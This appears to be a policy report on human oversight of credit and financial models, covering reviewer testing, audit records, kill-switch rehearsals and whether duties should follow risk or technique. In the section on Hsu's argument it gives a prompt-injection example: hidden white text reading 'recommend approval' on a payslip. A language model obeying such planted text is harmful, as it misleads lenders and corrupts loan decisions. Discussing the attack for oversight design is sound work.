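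Reviewers could also decide before they see the score, so that it doesn't influence them. Good evidence supports combining independent judgements. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made different mistakes.

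But a reviewer who decides first may be reluctant to change her mind. In one laboratory study covered by *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A lender could avoid this problem by sending every case where the underwriter's decision differs from the model's to a second underwriter. The Chinese lender's officers get the model's report before they interview the applicant, so their results can't show whether interviewing first would work better.

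Time pressure makes review worse. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less profit at the busiest times of day and on working days around national holidays. Officers also added less when they asked borrowers for hard data the model had already processed, a request the researchers treat as a sign of algorithm aversion.

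Pay can matter even more. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank that began paying some loan officers by the volume they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper. The officers had started to rely more on hard data, so the bank lost the judgement it needed them for.

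The Chinese lender had similar problems. Officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues added about 0.7 percentage points less profit as a share of the amount lent. Those who came from the same place as the borrower added about 1 point less. In July 2024 the lender began giving loan quality and quantity equal weight when it assessed officers. After that, these problems did less damage and the officers' private information became more valuable. But fatigue and algorithm aversion did more damage, so better incentives don't remove the need for reasonable workloads.

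### Simple and complex models

None of these lending studies gave reviewers a simple model and a complex one for the same applications. Chen and colleagues studied a lender that uses boosted trees, Costello and colleagues studied a platform with a neural network, and Gaudeul and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees. The studies also differ in their borrowers, their tasks and what people could change, so comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of the technique.

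Vaccaro and colleagues found that results varied with the type of AI, but they compared separate experiments with different tasks and participants. *Rise of the Machines* compares simple and complex loans, which differs from comparing simple and complex models because a complex model can score a simple loan.

Being able to read a simple scorecard's weights may not help people oversee it better. Green cites research in which transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors. An underwriter can see that a scorecard gives 20 points for three years in the same job and still not know whether it should give 10.

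## Proving that the review was real

Reviewers differ so much in how many errors they catch that a firm proves little by showing that it has reviewers. In a footnote to its November framework for examiners, the OCC says it prepared the document with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. A reader can't tell from this whether the person rewrote half the document or made only minor changes, though the statement may be true. Lenders make the same kind of claim about their loan decisions, and an examiner, an auditor or a court may ask them to prove it.

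A firm can use good records to establish that an underwriter looked at a case, but it has to test her to learn whether she would have noticed a mistake.

### The record of one decision

Suppose the car lender's scorecard recommends approving a $15,000 loan, an underwriter refuses it, and the applicant sues two years later. To reconstruct what happened, the lender needs eight items that its system saved at the time.

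| Item | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Scorecard 3.2 with a 5% cut-off | Someone may have changed the cut-off without changing the version number |
| Inputs | Income of $48,000, from the application form | A later correction may have overwritten the figure the model used |
| Output | 4%, approve | The system may have kept "approve" and lost the 4% |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, its main factors and the form | The log may list pages she could have opened, not those she did |
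| Time spent | 11 minutes | She may have left the file open while she did something else |
| Decision | Refuse | She may have entered it after the customer already had an answer |
| Reason | "Employer says she left in January" | She may have copied it from another file |
| Authority | May decide loans up to $25,000 | The software may not let her save a refusal, whatever her job description allows |

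A record of the review can easily omit what the reviewer saw, because the software already stores the inputs and people tend to assume she read them all. If the credit report was on a second tab that she never opened, she could not have noticed that it belonged to the wrong person.

Several responses to the Financial Stability Board's June consultation addressed this kind of evidence. Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* argues that oversight and monitoring don't always show why a firm was justified in relying on a particular output when it made a decision. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* warns that a firm can have policies, committee minutes and regular reports and still leave a supervisor with no ready way to test whether the controls worked when the decision was made. The company wants time-stamped, traceable records for important AI systems.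 It is a vendor, and vendors tend to favour more systems, but its argument is sound because minutes from a meeting three weeks after a decision can't establish what was on the underwriter's screen at the time.

GFMA (2026), the trade body for large financial firms, worries about the opposite mistake. It wants lighter documentation for low-risk uses, where it argues that automated monitoring can be more sustainable than "manual review steps that are not value-adding". That is reasonable for the marketing email tool. For a refused loan, software can save most of the eight items automatically, so a full record requires little more from the underwriter than a sentence of explanation.

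The record is harder to assemble when firms buy their systems. GFMA points out that the big AI providers often have their own audit logs and control interfaces, which firms can't carry over from one provider to another. A lender that buys its underwriting assistant and fraud agent from different companies may have to piece together the record of one decision from two logs with different clocks and formats.

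An auditor can check a scorecard's record by running the saved inputs through the saved version of the scorecard, which should give the recorded result again. This may not work for a language model, which can word its answer differently each time, so the lender has to keep the text the underwriter read.

### The record of one model

To show why it was using that scorecard, the lender needs a second record that covers the model's whole life, because the file on a single loan won't contain the reason.

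| Item | What the firm should be able to produce | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | The scores, the date and the name of whoever confirmed them | The lender may have extended the model to far more loans since then |
| Approval | The approver, the reasons and any conditions | Minutes may record a vote but not whether anyone asked a question |
| Validation findings | Each fault, its owner and the date of the repair | "Closed" may mean that someone accepted the fault, not that anyone fixed it |
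| Limits | The permitted uses and sums, with every breach | A clean record may mean that the limit is too high to matter |
| Changes | Every version, with its tests and approval | Several small changes may add up to a large one |
| Exceptions | The reason, the deadline and the extra monitoring | Staff may have extended the deadline four times |

The RBI's June draft covers most of this. Under it, firms should document the reasons for each approval, assess the impact of every change before making it, and keep a log of changes, versions and approvals. A validation report should reach the board's risk committee, or the firm's delegate, within three months of validation ending.

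Each firm also defines which changes are "material" and therefore require new validation and approval. A lender might set the threshold at a 5% rise in the number of loan approvals. Three changes that each add 4% would fall below it but together raise loan approvals by more than 12%. The lender can catch this combined increase by comparing each new version with the last one the validators tested, instead of with last month's.

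### How long to keep the records

The RBI's draft says firms should keep a retired model in their inventory for at least ten years from the date they retire it or the date they stop using it as a backup or benchmark, whichever is later. If a lender retires a scorecard in 2028 but compares its replacement against it until 2030, the entry should stay in the inventory until 2040. The draft applies the same minimum period to the model's documentation but sets none for records of individual decisions. Firms should check these points against the final December guidance.

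The EU's AI Act has separate rules for logs and documentation, which will apply to high-risk credit and insurance systems from 2 December 2027:

- The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
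- Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use.
- Financial institutions that are subject to EU governance rules keep the logs and documentation as part of the records they already maintain under financial services law.

Six months is too short a minimum for keeping credit logs. If borrowers who default typically do so after two years, a lender that deleted its logs after six months would have none to examine when the losses arrived. The Act also requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A credit log that never identifies the underwriter might therefore satisfy the Act's logging article without providing any proof that she reviewed the result.

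In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after they notify her of the decision. A more useful period would be the life of the loan plus any time after it when she can still sue. Privacy law may limit how long a lender can keep the data, so the lender should record why it needs the data for that long.

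### What an override rate can reveal

The Financial Stability Board advises firms to look for rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve outputs without really examining them, and to track overrides. But an override rate means little until the firm knows how often the model is wrong.

Say that reviewers look at 10,000 of a model's decisions and overturn 1% of them, or 100. An independent audit then finds that the model was wrong in 5% of cases, or 500. Even if every overturned decision was an error, the reviewers caught at most:

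100 / 500 = 20%

The reviewers caught fewer errors than that if some of the decisions they overrode were correct. If 40 of the 100 overrides were unnecessary, they caught only 60 errors, or 12% of the total. If the model had been wrong in just 1% of cases, the same 100 overrides could mean that the reviewers found every error or none.

Auditors would normally check a sample, which adds uncertainty. If they find 20 errors in 400 randomly chosen decisions, the true error rate could plausibly be between 3.3% and 7.6%. The reviewers could then have caught at most about 13% to 30% of the errors, which is still poor enough to act on.

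The auditors have to judge the model's original answers. If they check the final decisions, they will miss the errors that reviewers have already corrected and make the model look better than it is. They should also reach their own view before they see what the reviewers decided, or they may just agree with them.

Making the override rate a target would be a mistake. An underwriter whose manager expects her to override 3% of the model's decisions will override 3%, including some good decisions that she reverses only to fill the quota.

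### Planting known errors

A more direct test is to put files with known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray software that sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag.

If a lender plants 60 errors and its underwriters catch 45, the catch rate is 75%. The sample is small, so the lender should also calculate a 95% interval. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the catch rate p, the number of planted errors n, and z = 1.96:

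[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the team catches 45 of 60 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 63% to 84%. That is precise enough to tell a working review from a useless one, but not to rank the staff. If the errors are split evenly among five underwriters and one catches nine of her 12, her interval runs from 47% to 91%. Narrowing the team's interval to about five points either side would take nearly 300 planted errors.

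An underwriter who refuses every loan would catch every wrong approval, so the test also needs files that the model decided correctly. Suppose the lender adds 300 such files and the underwriters wrongly reverse six, or 2%. If the model is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 decisions and the underwriters catch 75% of those errors, they correct 37.5 decisions and wrongly reverse 19 (2% of the other 950). Review then leaves 18.5 more decisions correct per 1,000.

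The 360 test files would take 72 hours at 12 minutes each. Over a quarter of 65 working days, that is just over an hour a day for the whole team, which the five underwriters could fit into their three spare hours. Spreading the files out would also add only 60 errors to some 10,400 real files. If a firm put all 60 errors into one afternoon's work, the underwriters would soon notice and read more carefully than usual.

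The lender must make sure that a test can't hurt anyone. Staff should build the test files from old, closed cases with invented names, and never alter a live applicant's file. Each test file needs a mark that the payment system can read but the underwriter can't see, so that no decision on the file releases money, sends a refusal letter or triggers a credit check. The same mark should keep the file out of loan-loss calculations and the next model's training data. Someone outside the lending team should hold the list of errors and remove any leftover test files at the end.

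Telling underwriters that tests happen, but not when, is fairer and probably more useful. They should learn the correct answer soon after each decision. Punishing someone for one missed file would mostly teach people to look for the tests.

A high catch rate can still be misleading, because the people who write the test choose how hard it is. An extra zero on an income is easier to notice than a plausible payslip from an employer that closed last year. If the same team catches 75% of planted errors but an audit suggests that it catches no more than 20% of real ones, the planted errors were probably too easy. Past incidents and near misses are a better source of test cases than anything staff invent. Planted files also cannot test for a wrong weight in the scorecard.

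### Blind second reviews

Planted files contain only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the lender can give a random sample of real applications to a second underwriter, who sees neither the first underwriter's decision nor the model's score. The sample should include refusals, because the lender has no repayment data to check them against.

High agreement between the two is less impressive than it sounds. If each of them approves 95% of applications, they would agree 90.5% of the time even if they decided independently at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts this chance agreement. For underwriters who agree on 92% of files:

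kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. At 0.16, whether an applicant is refused depends heavily on which reviewer handles the file.

When two underwriters disagree, a senior colleague can decide who was right, preferably after getting a new fact, for example by phoning the employer. Two underwriters with the same training may also miss the same thing and agree on the wrong answer.

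### Rehearsing a shutdown

Many banks would have no shutdown procedure to rehearse. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The study found most banks unprepared to stop an AI model that had gone wrong or to report the failure.

An emergency stop also has to be tested. Certavixx Technologies lists an untested stop and a missing audit trail among the few weaknesses that good practice elsewhere can't offset. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework envisages that banks may test how they detect, contain and suspend their more consequential systems, and how they recover afterwards.

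At the car lender, the head of credit might suspend automatic approvals at 10 a.m. on a quiet Tuesday. Observers would note how long the order took to work, which approvals were already on their way to customers, and whether the deputy could have given the order if the head of credit had been away. They would also track the backlog. The five underwriters can review 175 files a day in total and the lender receives 2,000, so on a full day the backlog would exceed 1,800 by evening. Even if the suspension worked perfectly, the lender would have no practical way to run without the model.

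A first rehearsal can cover a single region, so that most customers notice nothing. The record should include the restart, because somebody has to decide that the model is safe again and work through the queued cases without approving them in bulk.

### Signs that nobody is really reviewing

Between tests, a firm can check its ordinary records for signs that reviews were not real. If an underwriter agreed with the model in 498 of 500 cases, and audits put the model's error rate at 5%, she corrected at most two of about 25 errors. Without the audit figure, her high rate of agreement could simply mean that the model is excellent.

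A firm can learn more from the review time of each file than from the average. If a reviewer spends 40 seconds on each of nine files and leaves a tenth open for 114 minutes, the average is exactly the 12 minutes that the lender budgeted. Some files do take only 40 seconds, for instance when a required document is missing, so a manager should read a few of the quick ones before accusing anybody.

Identical reasons on many files are another warning sign, although the files may really share a problem. Pulling 20 files with the same reason and checking each for the stated fact can help show whether they do. This sign is becoming less reliable because an underwriter can now have a language model write 50 different explanations for files she hasn't read.

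The most serious sign that a review wasn't real is that the reviewer couldn't change the result. If managers reversed 18 of her last 20 overrides, she is at best an adviser. The firm should count how many overrides took effect, and someone should log in with her permissions and try to refuse a test file.

### Auditing the reviewers

Lending managers should not run any of these checks, because they would be assessing their own department's work. The second line could run the planted tests and blind reviews, while internal audit checks that the tests were fair and that someone acted on the results. If the auditors wrote the test files themselves, they could hardly give an independent opinion on them.

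The auditors should draw their own sample from the raw logs, because if they ask the lending team for examples of good overrides, they will see only good ones. They can then trace each case from the saved inputs to the letter the customer received, and check whether anyone fixed the faults found in some earlier validations.

Banks must separate this work more strictly in some countries than in others. The RBI wants a "robust and independent" audit function as the third line of defence. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the American guidance of April 2026 as more flexible on internal audit. That flexibility helps a small bank, but at any bank the person who checks the underwriters should not earn a bonus from their loans.

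Some firms will want AI to do part of the monitoring. Certavixx Technologies argues that this works only if the monitor is independent of what it monitors. If an underwriting assistant and the software that checks it run on the same language model, both may misread the same payslip, and the log will still show a decision that passed two checks.

### What examiners ask

In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that US regulators at the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks, in routine examinations, to map out their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, republished in The Daily Record, 2026).

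Examiners asked banks what limits they place on their systems and what data those systems can reach. They also asked about human oversight, kill switches and who has the authority to step in. They asked about suppliers and their subcontractors, and how a bank would leave a supplier after a security failure. The questions came in writing and in conversation, and were meant to gather information rather than prescribe particular controls. The Fed declined to comment and the OCC did not respond.

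The Quartz article *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) cites Reuters and its three sources as saying that every bank review now includes some discussion of AI. In the Reuters text, only one of the three said that. The claim may well be true, but it rests on one anonymous person.

Scrutiny seems to have increased since. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people in October on regulators' growing efforts to contain AI risks. In November the OCC made "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls continue to work, one of the six pillars of its framework. A bank that says it has a kill switch would be wise to have the report of its last rehearsal ready.

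*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Insurance regulators in twelve states have been testing a set of AI questions for insurers since March, according to NAIC (2026), the association of state insurance commissioners. Some states added the questions to examinations already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Under the revision in NAIC's *Summary of Changes* (2026), regulators may let an insurer limit one part of its answers to systems above a materiality threshold that the insurer chooses and discloses. An examiner who receives answers limited in this way should ask to see a few systems just below the threshold.

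## Whether the duty should follow model risk or technique

An insurer that chooses its own materiality threshold also decides which of its systems an examiner will look at. Lawmakers could prevent this by attaching the duty of human oversight to a technique, such as machine learning, but then a spreadsheet that prices $2 billion of loans might get no oversight. The harm a tool could do is a better guide than its technique to how much oversight it needs. Technique matters mainly because some checks that work on a scorecard fail on a language model.

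### The case for following the risk

In the OCC's example, a rules-based payment agent could be riskier than a sophisticated drafting assistant. Suppose the agent pays every invoice that matches an order, and a clerk loads the same file of 400 invoices twice. If the invoices average $20,000, the agent pays $8 million that the bank doesn't owe. A wrong figure in the assistant's draft does no harm if a colleague corrects it before anyone acts on it. A duty that applied only to AI would cover the assistant but not the agent.

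Firms also use a single technique for tasks with very different risks. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, the vendor Certavixx Technologies gives the example of one language model that summarises research, recommends consumer loans to an underwriter and makes payments. The company wants controls to depend on what a system is authorised to do and what happens if it fails. A requirement that a second person approve payments would then apply to the OCC's rules-based agent as well as to the language model.

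If the duty depends on technique, a firm could try to avoid it by redesigning its system or, more easily, by relabelling it. Certavixx Technologies warns of "classification arbitrage", in which a firm calls a system that takes actions a "workflow tool" or a "copilot" to avoid the rules for agents. As an example of redesign, suppose a lender uses an algorithm to find the 300 rules that best reproduce its boosted-tree scorecard, and staff then type those rules into the loan software. The new system refuses nearly the same people, but the lender can now argue that it only executes rules written by people. Redesign can help applicants if the lender ends up with a scorecard it can explain, but it hurts them if the lender gives up accuracy just to escape the law.

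Definitions of AI can also change. PwC's *Every Model Matters*, written with three German banks, reports that Commerzbank currently includes regression models in its AI inventory but plans to adopt a narrower definition, in line with the European Central Bank's, that excludes them. If a duty applied only to "AI", a regression could lose its human oversight without any change to the model.

### The case for following the technique

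Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, argues the opposite in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). He worries that banks and supervisors will treat generative AI as "close enough" to things they already know how to control. They made this mistake with credit ratings before 2008, when they treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was a large company's debt or a repackaged bundle of mortgages, and so missed the risk building up.

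Hsu lists five properties that set generative AI apart. Users can give it almost any instruction in ordinary language, it is hard to interpret, it does things nobody programmed it to, it can take actions, and banks depend on outside suppliers for it. Each property can defeat a familiar check. For example, an applicant could hide the words "recommend approval" in white text on a payslip, and a language model reading it might follow the instruction. A scorecard takes only the income figure, so hidden text can't influence it.

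Validation also changes, because an analyst can compare a scorecard's predicted defaults with actual ones, but an assistant that answers any question has no single prediction to check. Hsu argues that standard validation techniques can't be applied to such systems. Banks need "evals", sets of test tasks that measure, for example, how often the system invents facts.

Tests cover much less of what a self-directed system might do than of what a rules-based one might do. A rules-based agent with six yes-or-no conditions has 64 (2⁶) possible combinations, and staff can test every one. An AI agent that chooses among ten tools at each of six steps has a million (10⁶) possible sequences, so 2,000 tests would cover 0.2% of them. Many of those sequences would be pointless or nearly identical, so the difference in useful coverage is smaller than these figures suggest, but testers may not know beforehand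 which sequences matter.

A supplier's update can alter a system without changing its materiality. If a bank validates its underwriting assistant in March and the supplier changes the underlying model in April, the March validation does not cover the updated system.

These are good reasons for different checks, but they support a narrower rule than "more oversight for AI". Hsu separates generative AI from machine learning, so his argument gives no reason to treat a boosted-tree scorecard like a chatbot. Two of his five properties, taking actions and depending on a supplier, also depend on how a firm sets up a tool. The OCC's rules-based agent can take actions, and a lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau depends on a supplier. Hsu also approves of banks that rank their AI uses by risk and scrutinize the riskiest more.

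#### Bright lines and lenient grades

A rule based on technique is easier for examiners to apply, because they can often find out in minutes whether a system contains a language model. To check a firm's risk rating, they have to work out what the tool is for, how much money depends on it and what could go wrong. At half a day per tool, re-rating an inventory of 300 would take 150 working days, so examiners mostly have to trust the firm's ratings.

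Model owners' preference for a lower tier can then decide borderline cases. If a tool's worst plausible loss is between $5 million and $50 million, and the top tier starts at $20 million, an owner who wants to launch next month will be able to make a good case for $15 million, which keeps the tool out of the top tier.

A rule based on technique also leaves firms room to classify their models leniently. The status of logistic regression under the EU's AI Act is still uncertain, and India's June draft lets each firm define which of its models count as AI. A supervisor who wants a clear rule can base it on other facts that are easy to check, such as the size of a loan portfolio or whether a tool can send money without approval.

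### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

Three large losses show how the two kinds of rule might work. Suppose a materiality rule requires a firm to have independent staff test any tool that could cost it more than 1% of its capital or seriously harm a customer. The firm must also set limits on the tool and name someone who can stop it. Suppose a technique rule imposes the same duties, but only for machine learning, generative AI and AI agents.

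In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades, which were very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank measured the portfolio's risk partly by Value at Risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss the portfolio should not exceed on most days. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes that the bank changed its VaR model during the period of the losses.

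The official account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to the passages in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the man who developed the new model also operated it, at the portfolio manager's request. The model had untested parts and relied on someone uploading trading data by hand every day. When the bank switched to it, the calculated risk fell by half overnight.

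The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and one contained a simple mistake, described in the blog post *The Importance of Excel* (2013), which quotes the bank's own report. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum:

correct: (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

spreadsheet: (new − old) / (new + old)

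If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet should calculate a change of 9.5%, but it calculates 4.8%. It always gives half the correct figure, so the market looked calmer than it was. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that this error lowered the VaR. The new model also used a different method, so the error may not explain the whole overnight fall.

A rule based on technique would have required nothing here, since the model was ordinary statistics in a spreadsheet. A materiality rule would have required independent testing, but SR 11-7 already called for that whatever a model's technique. ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes the bank's reviewers, who examined the model and found the manual process "error prone". They still approved the model and asked for the process to be automated, but nobody automated it.

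The reviewers were also under pressure. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes an email in which the trader who supervised the model's developer told him to keep the pressure on. A trade-press report on the Senate's findings, *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, connects the models to efforts to reduce the capital the bank had to hold. Lenient grading was therefore a real problem. Making approval expire unless someone automated the spreadsheets might have fixed it, but a strict rule based on whether a model uses AI would not have.

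Case-level review of the trades would probably have done little, because a reviewer who checked a trade against the VaR limit would have relied on the faulty figure. Reviewing one day's VaR could have helped a lot, because anyone who recalculated a single rate change by hand would have found the error. A second risk model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, close to the actual loss, but a risk manager dismissed it. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) concedes that scrutiny did not keep up as the unit's activities became more complex.

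### Knight Capital's missed server

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software update, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before the update, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on, so when orders arrived that morning, the eighth server started running the old function.

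The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and hadn't retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept trading after orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Neither rule would clearly have caught Knight's faulty router. Its code followed fixed instructions, so the technique rule would not have applied. The materiality rule would have covered the router only if Knight had recognised how much it could lose, and when Knight assessed its own controls in 2011, it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That omission did not require leniency, because each customer order was small and staff may never have imagined the router sending the same one thousands of times. A materiality rule limited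 to "models" might have excluded the router altogether.

The SEC's market access rule did apply, and nobody had to rate the router's risk or classify its technique first. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the rule. The rule did not prevent the loss, because Knight had not put the required controls in place, but the case shows that a bright-line rule can be based on an activity, such as trading directly on an exchange.

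People reviewing the 212 orders one by one would have found nothing wrong, since the customers' orders were genuine. Monitoring the system didn't help either. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and the $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated couldn't stop any orders. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made those servers run the old function too.

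A second person checking the update could have prevented the losses. The SEC found that such a reviewer might have noticed the missed server. Clear authority to disconnect the router would also have helped. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have cut them to about $51 million.

### Zillow's home prices

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business (Zillow Group, 2021). It had written down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected up to $265 million of further losses. The chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices.

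Shareholders who sued Zillow blame people as well as the algorithm. Their allegations, which have not been tested at trial, are set out in a 2024 court order that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court. Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and the views of pricing analysts. When it fell behind its competitors, managers allegedly began adding up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from strong demand and better pricing models, including a neural network. Bishop (2026) reports that the company agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval.

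The overlays may have been large enough to account for much of the write-down. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so the write-down was about $31,000 for each home it bought. The homes it sold brought in about $387,000 each, and a 7% overlay on that price would be about $27,000. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and the shareholders also point to a backlog of renovations that left Zillow holding homes for longer.

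Under the technique rule, Zillow would have had to test its neural network. If the testers had found the network accurate, they could have approved it even while managers added 7% to its prices, because the overlay isn't AI. Under the materiality rule, Zillow would have had to test the whole pricing process, including the overlay. Banking guidance on model risk did not apply to Zillow's home purchases, so either rule would have had to cover activity beyond most financial supervisors' authority.

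Zillow could have afforded to review each purchase, since checking 9,680 homes in a quarter at half an hour each would take about 11 people. Reviewers could have noticed a damp basement or an unusual street, but they would have struggled to see that price growth across the country was about to slow. If the shareholders are right, analysts were already making judgements about individual homes, and the overlay then raised the offers anyway. Oversight has to cover people's adjustments as well as the model.

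### Two ways to combine risk and technique

The EU's AI Act and India's June draft both use risk and technique but combine them differently. The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to AI systems with a use on the high-risk list. Suppose a bank has 200 important tools, of which 60 are AI and 40 have a listed use. The duties can apply to at most 40 tools, and to far fewer if most of those 40 use fixed rules instead of AI.

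The Indian draft sets a minimum level of validation and approval for every model based on its materiality, and adds extra controls for AI models. The table applies both designs to the three losses and to three other tools, assuming each set of rules covers the firm.

| Tool | EU AI Act: listed use and AI | Indian draft: materiality, plus extra for AI |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet | No duty: not a listed use | Validation and committee approval |
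| Knight's order router | No duty: not a listed use | Probably validation and committee approval, as rules that affect decisions |
| Zillow's pricing process | No duty: buying homes is not a listed use | Validation and committee approval, with AI controls for the neural network |
| Boosted-tree scorecard for consumers | Human oversight duties | Validation, approval and AI controls |
| Rules-based payment agent | No duty: not a listed use | Validation and approval, but probably no AI controls |
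| Language model that drafts internal memos | No duty: not a listed use | Light validation and AI controls in proportion |

Lawmakers wrote the Act to protect people's safety and rights in every industry, and other laws deal with bank losses, so the EU result is less strange than it looks. But the Act would be a poor template for a general duty to oversee financially important models, because it would not have covered any of the three losses.

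The Indian design covers much more, but it leaves a gap for the payment agent. The agent can send money without approval, which is a good reason to require a kill switch and human monitoring. The AI chapter doesn't automatically require either unless the firm decides to call the agent AI. Tying each extra duty to the property that makes it necessary would close the gap. Any tool that acts without approval would need limits and a way to stop it, any tool that staff can't explain would need a second source to corroborate its results, and any tool that a supplier can change would need retesting after an update.

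A firm would still have to judge whether it can explain a model, and it might judge itself too leniently. An examiner can much more easily check whether a tool can send money.

### Who wants which rule, and who gains

The three German banks that worked with PwC want fewer overlapping rules. They propose that either supervisors issue guidance on how to apply the AI Act alongside existing rules for models, or the EU exempt financial services from the Act's model governance requirements and write one framework for both AI and non-AI models. Of the three, only Commerzbank has combined its own AI and model risk governance. Deka deliberately runs the two in parallel, and KfW has separate guidelines that refer to each other.

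Banks would save money under a single framework, because they could test and document each model once. The effect on borrowers depends on what the framework contains. Rules on model risk exist mainly to protect the bank, so an applicant for a car loan would have less protection if the exemption removed the AI Act's oversight duties without replacing them.

In the United States, a rule based on technique works in the other direction. The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which has given banks more flexibility. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance for making room for responsible innovation. The article accepts that the old guidance didn't fit language models but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. It predicts that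 examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems. The OCC's November framework partly answers the article's objection about the missing replacement.

Certavixx Technologies sees a further danger in the exclusion. If no single department owns an AI agent, the model, cybersecurity and purchasing teams may each check a part while nobody is responsible for the whole. The company wants firms to govern the entire system, including its permissions and the points where people decide. Both Certavixx and GFMA want controls to follow risk, but Certavixx expects this to mean more paperwork and GFMA expects less. Certavixx sells assurance, so it would gain from a rule that required firms to prove more about more systems. GFMA's members would gain from the lighter documentation it wants for low-risk uses.

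Supervisors disagree too. The OCC under Hsu's successor emphasises consequences over technical sophistication, while Hsu thinks AI needs a new approach. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. A risk-based duty gives supervisors more discretion, but they need enough skilled staff to challenge firms' ratings. A small authority might reasonably prefer a technique-based duty that it can enforce.

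Large banks can adapt most easily to a risk-based duty because they already have validators and committees. A small lender that runs on spreadsheets would gain from a rule limited to AI, which might not require it to validate anything. Suppliers of traditional scorecards would also gain, because lenders could avoid the duty by buying from them instead of from machine learning vendors.

A borrower whom a lender wrongly refuses has little reason to care which technique the lender used. A rule based on harm helps her only if it covers harm to borrowers.
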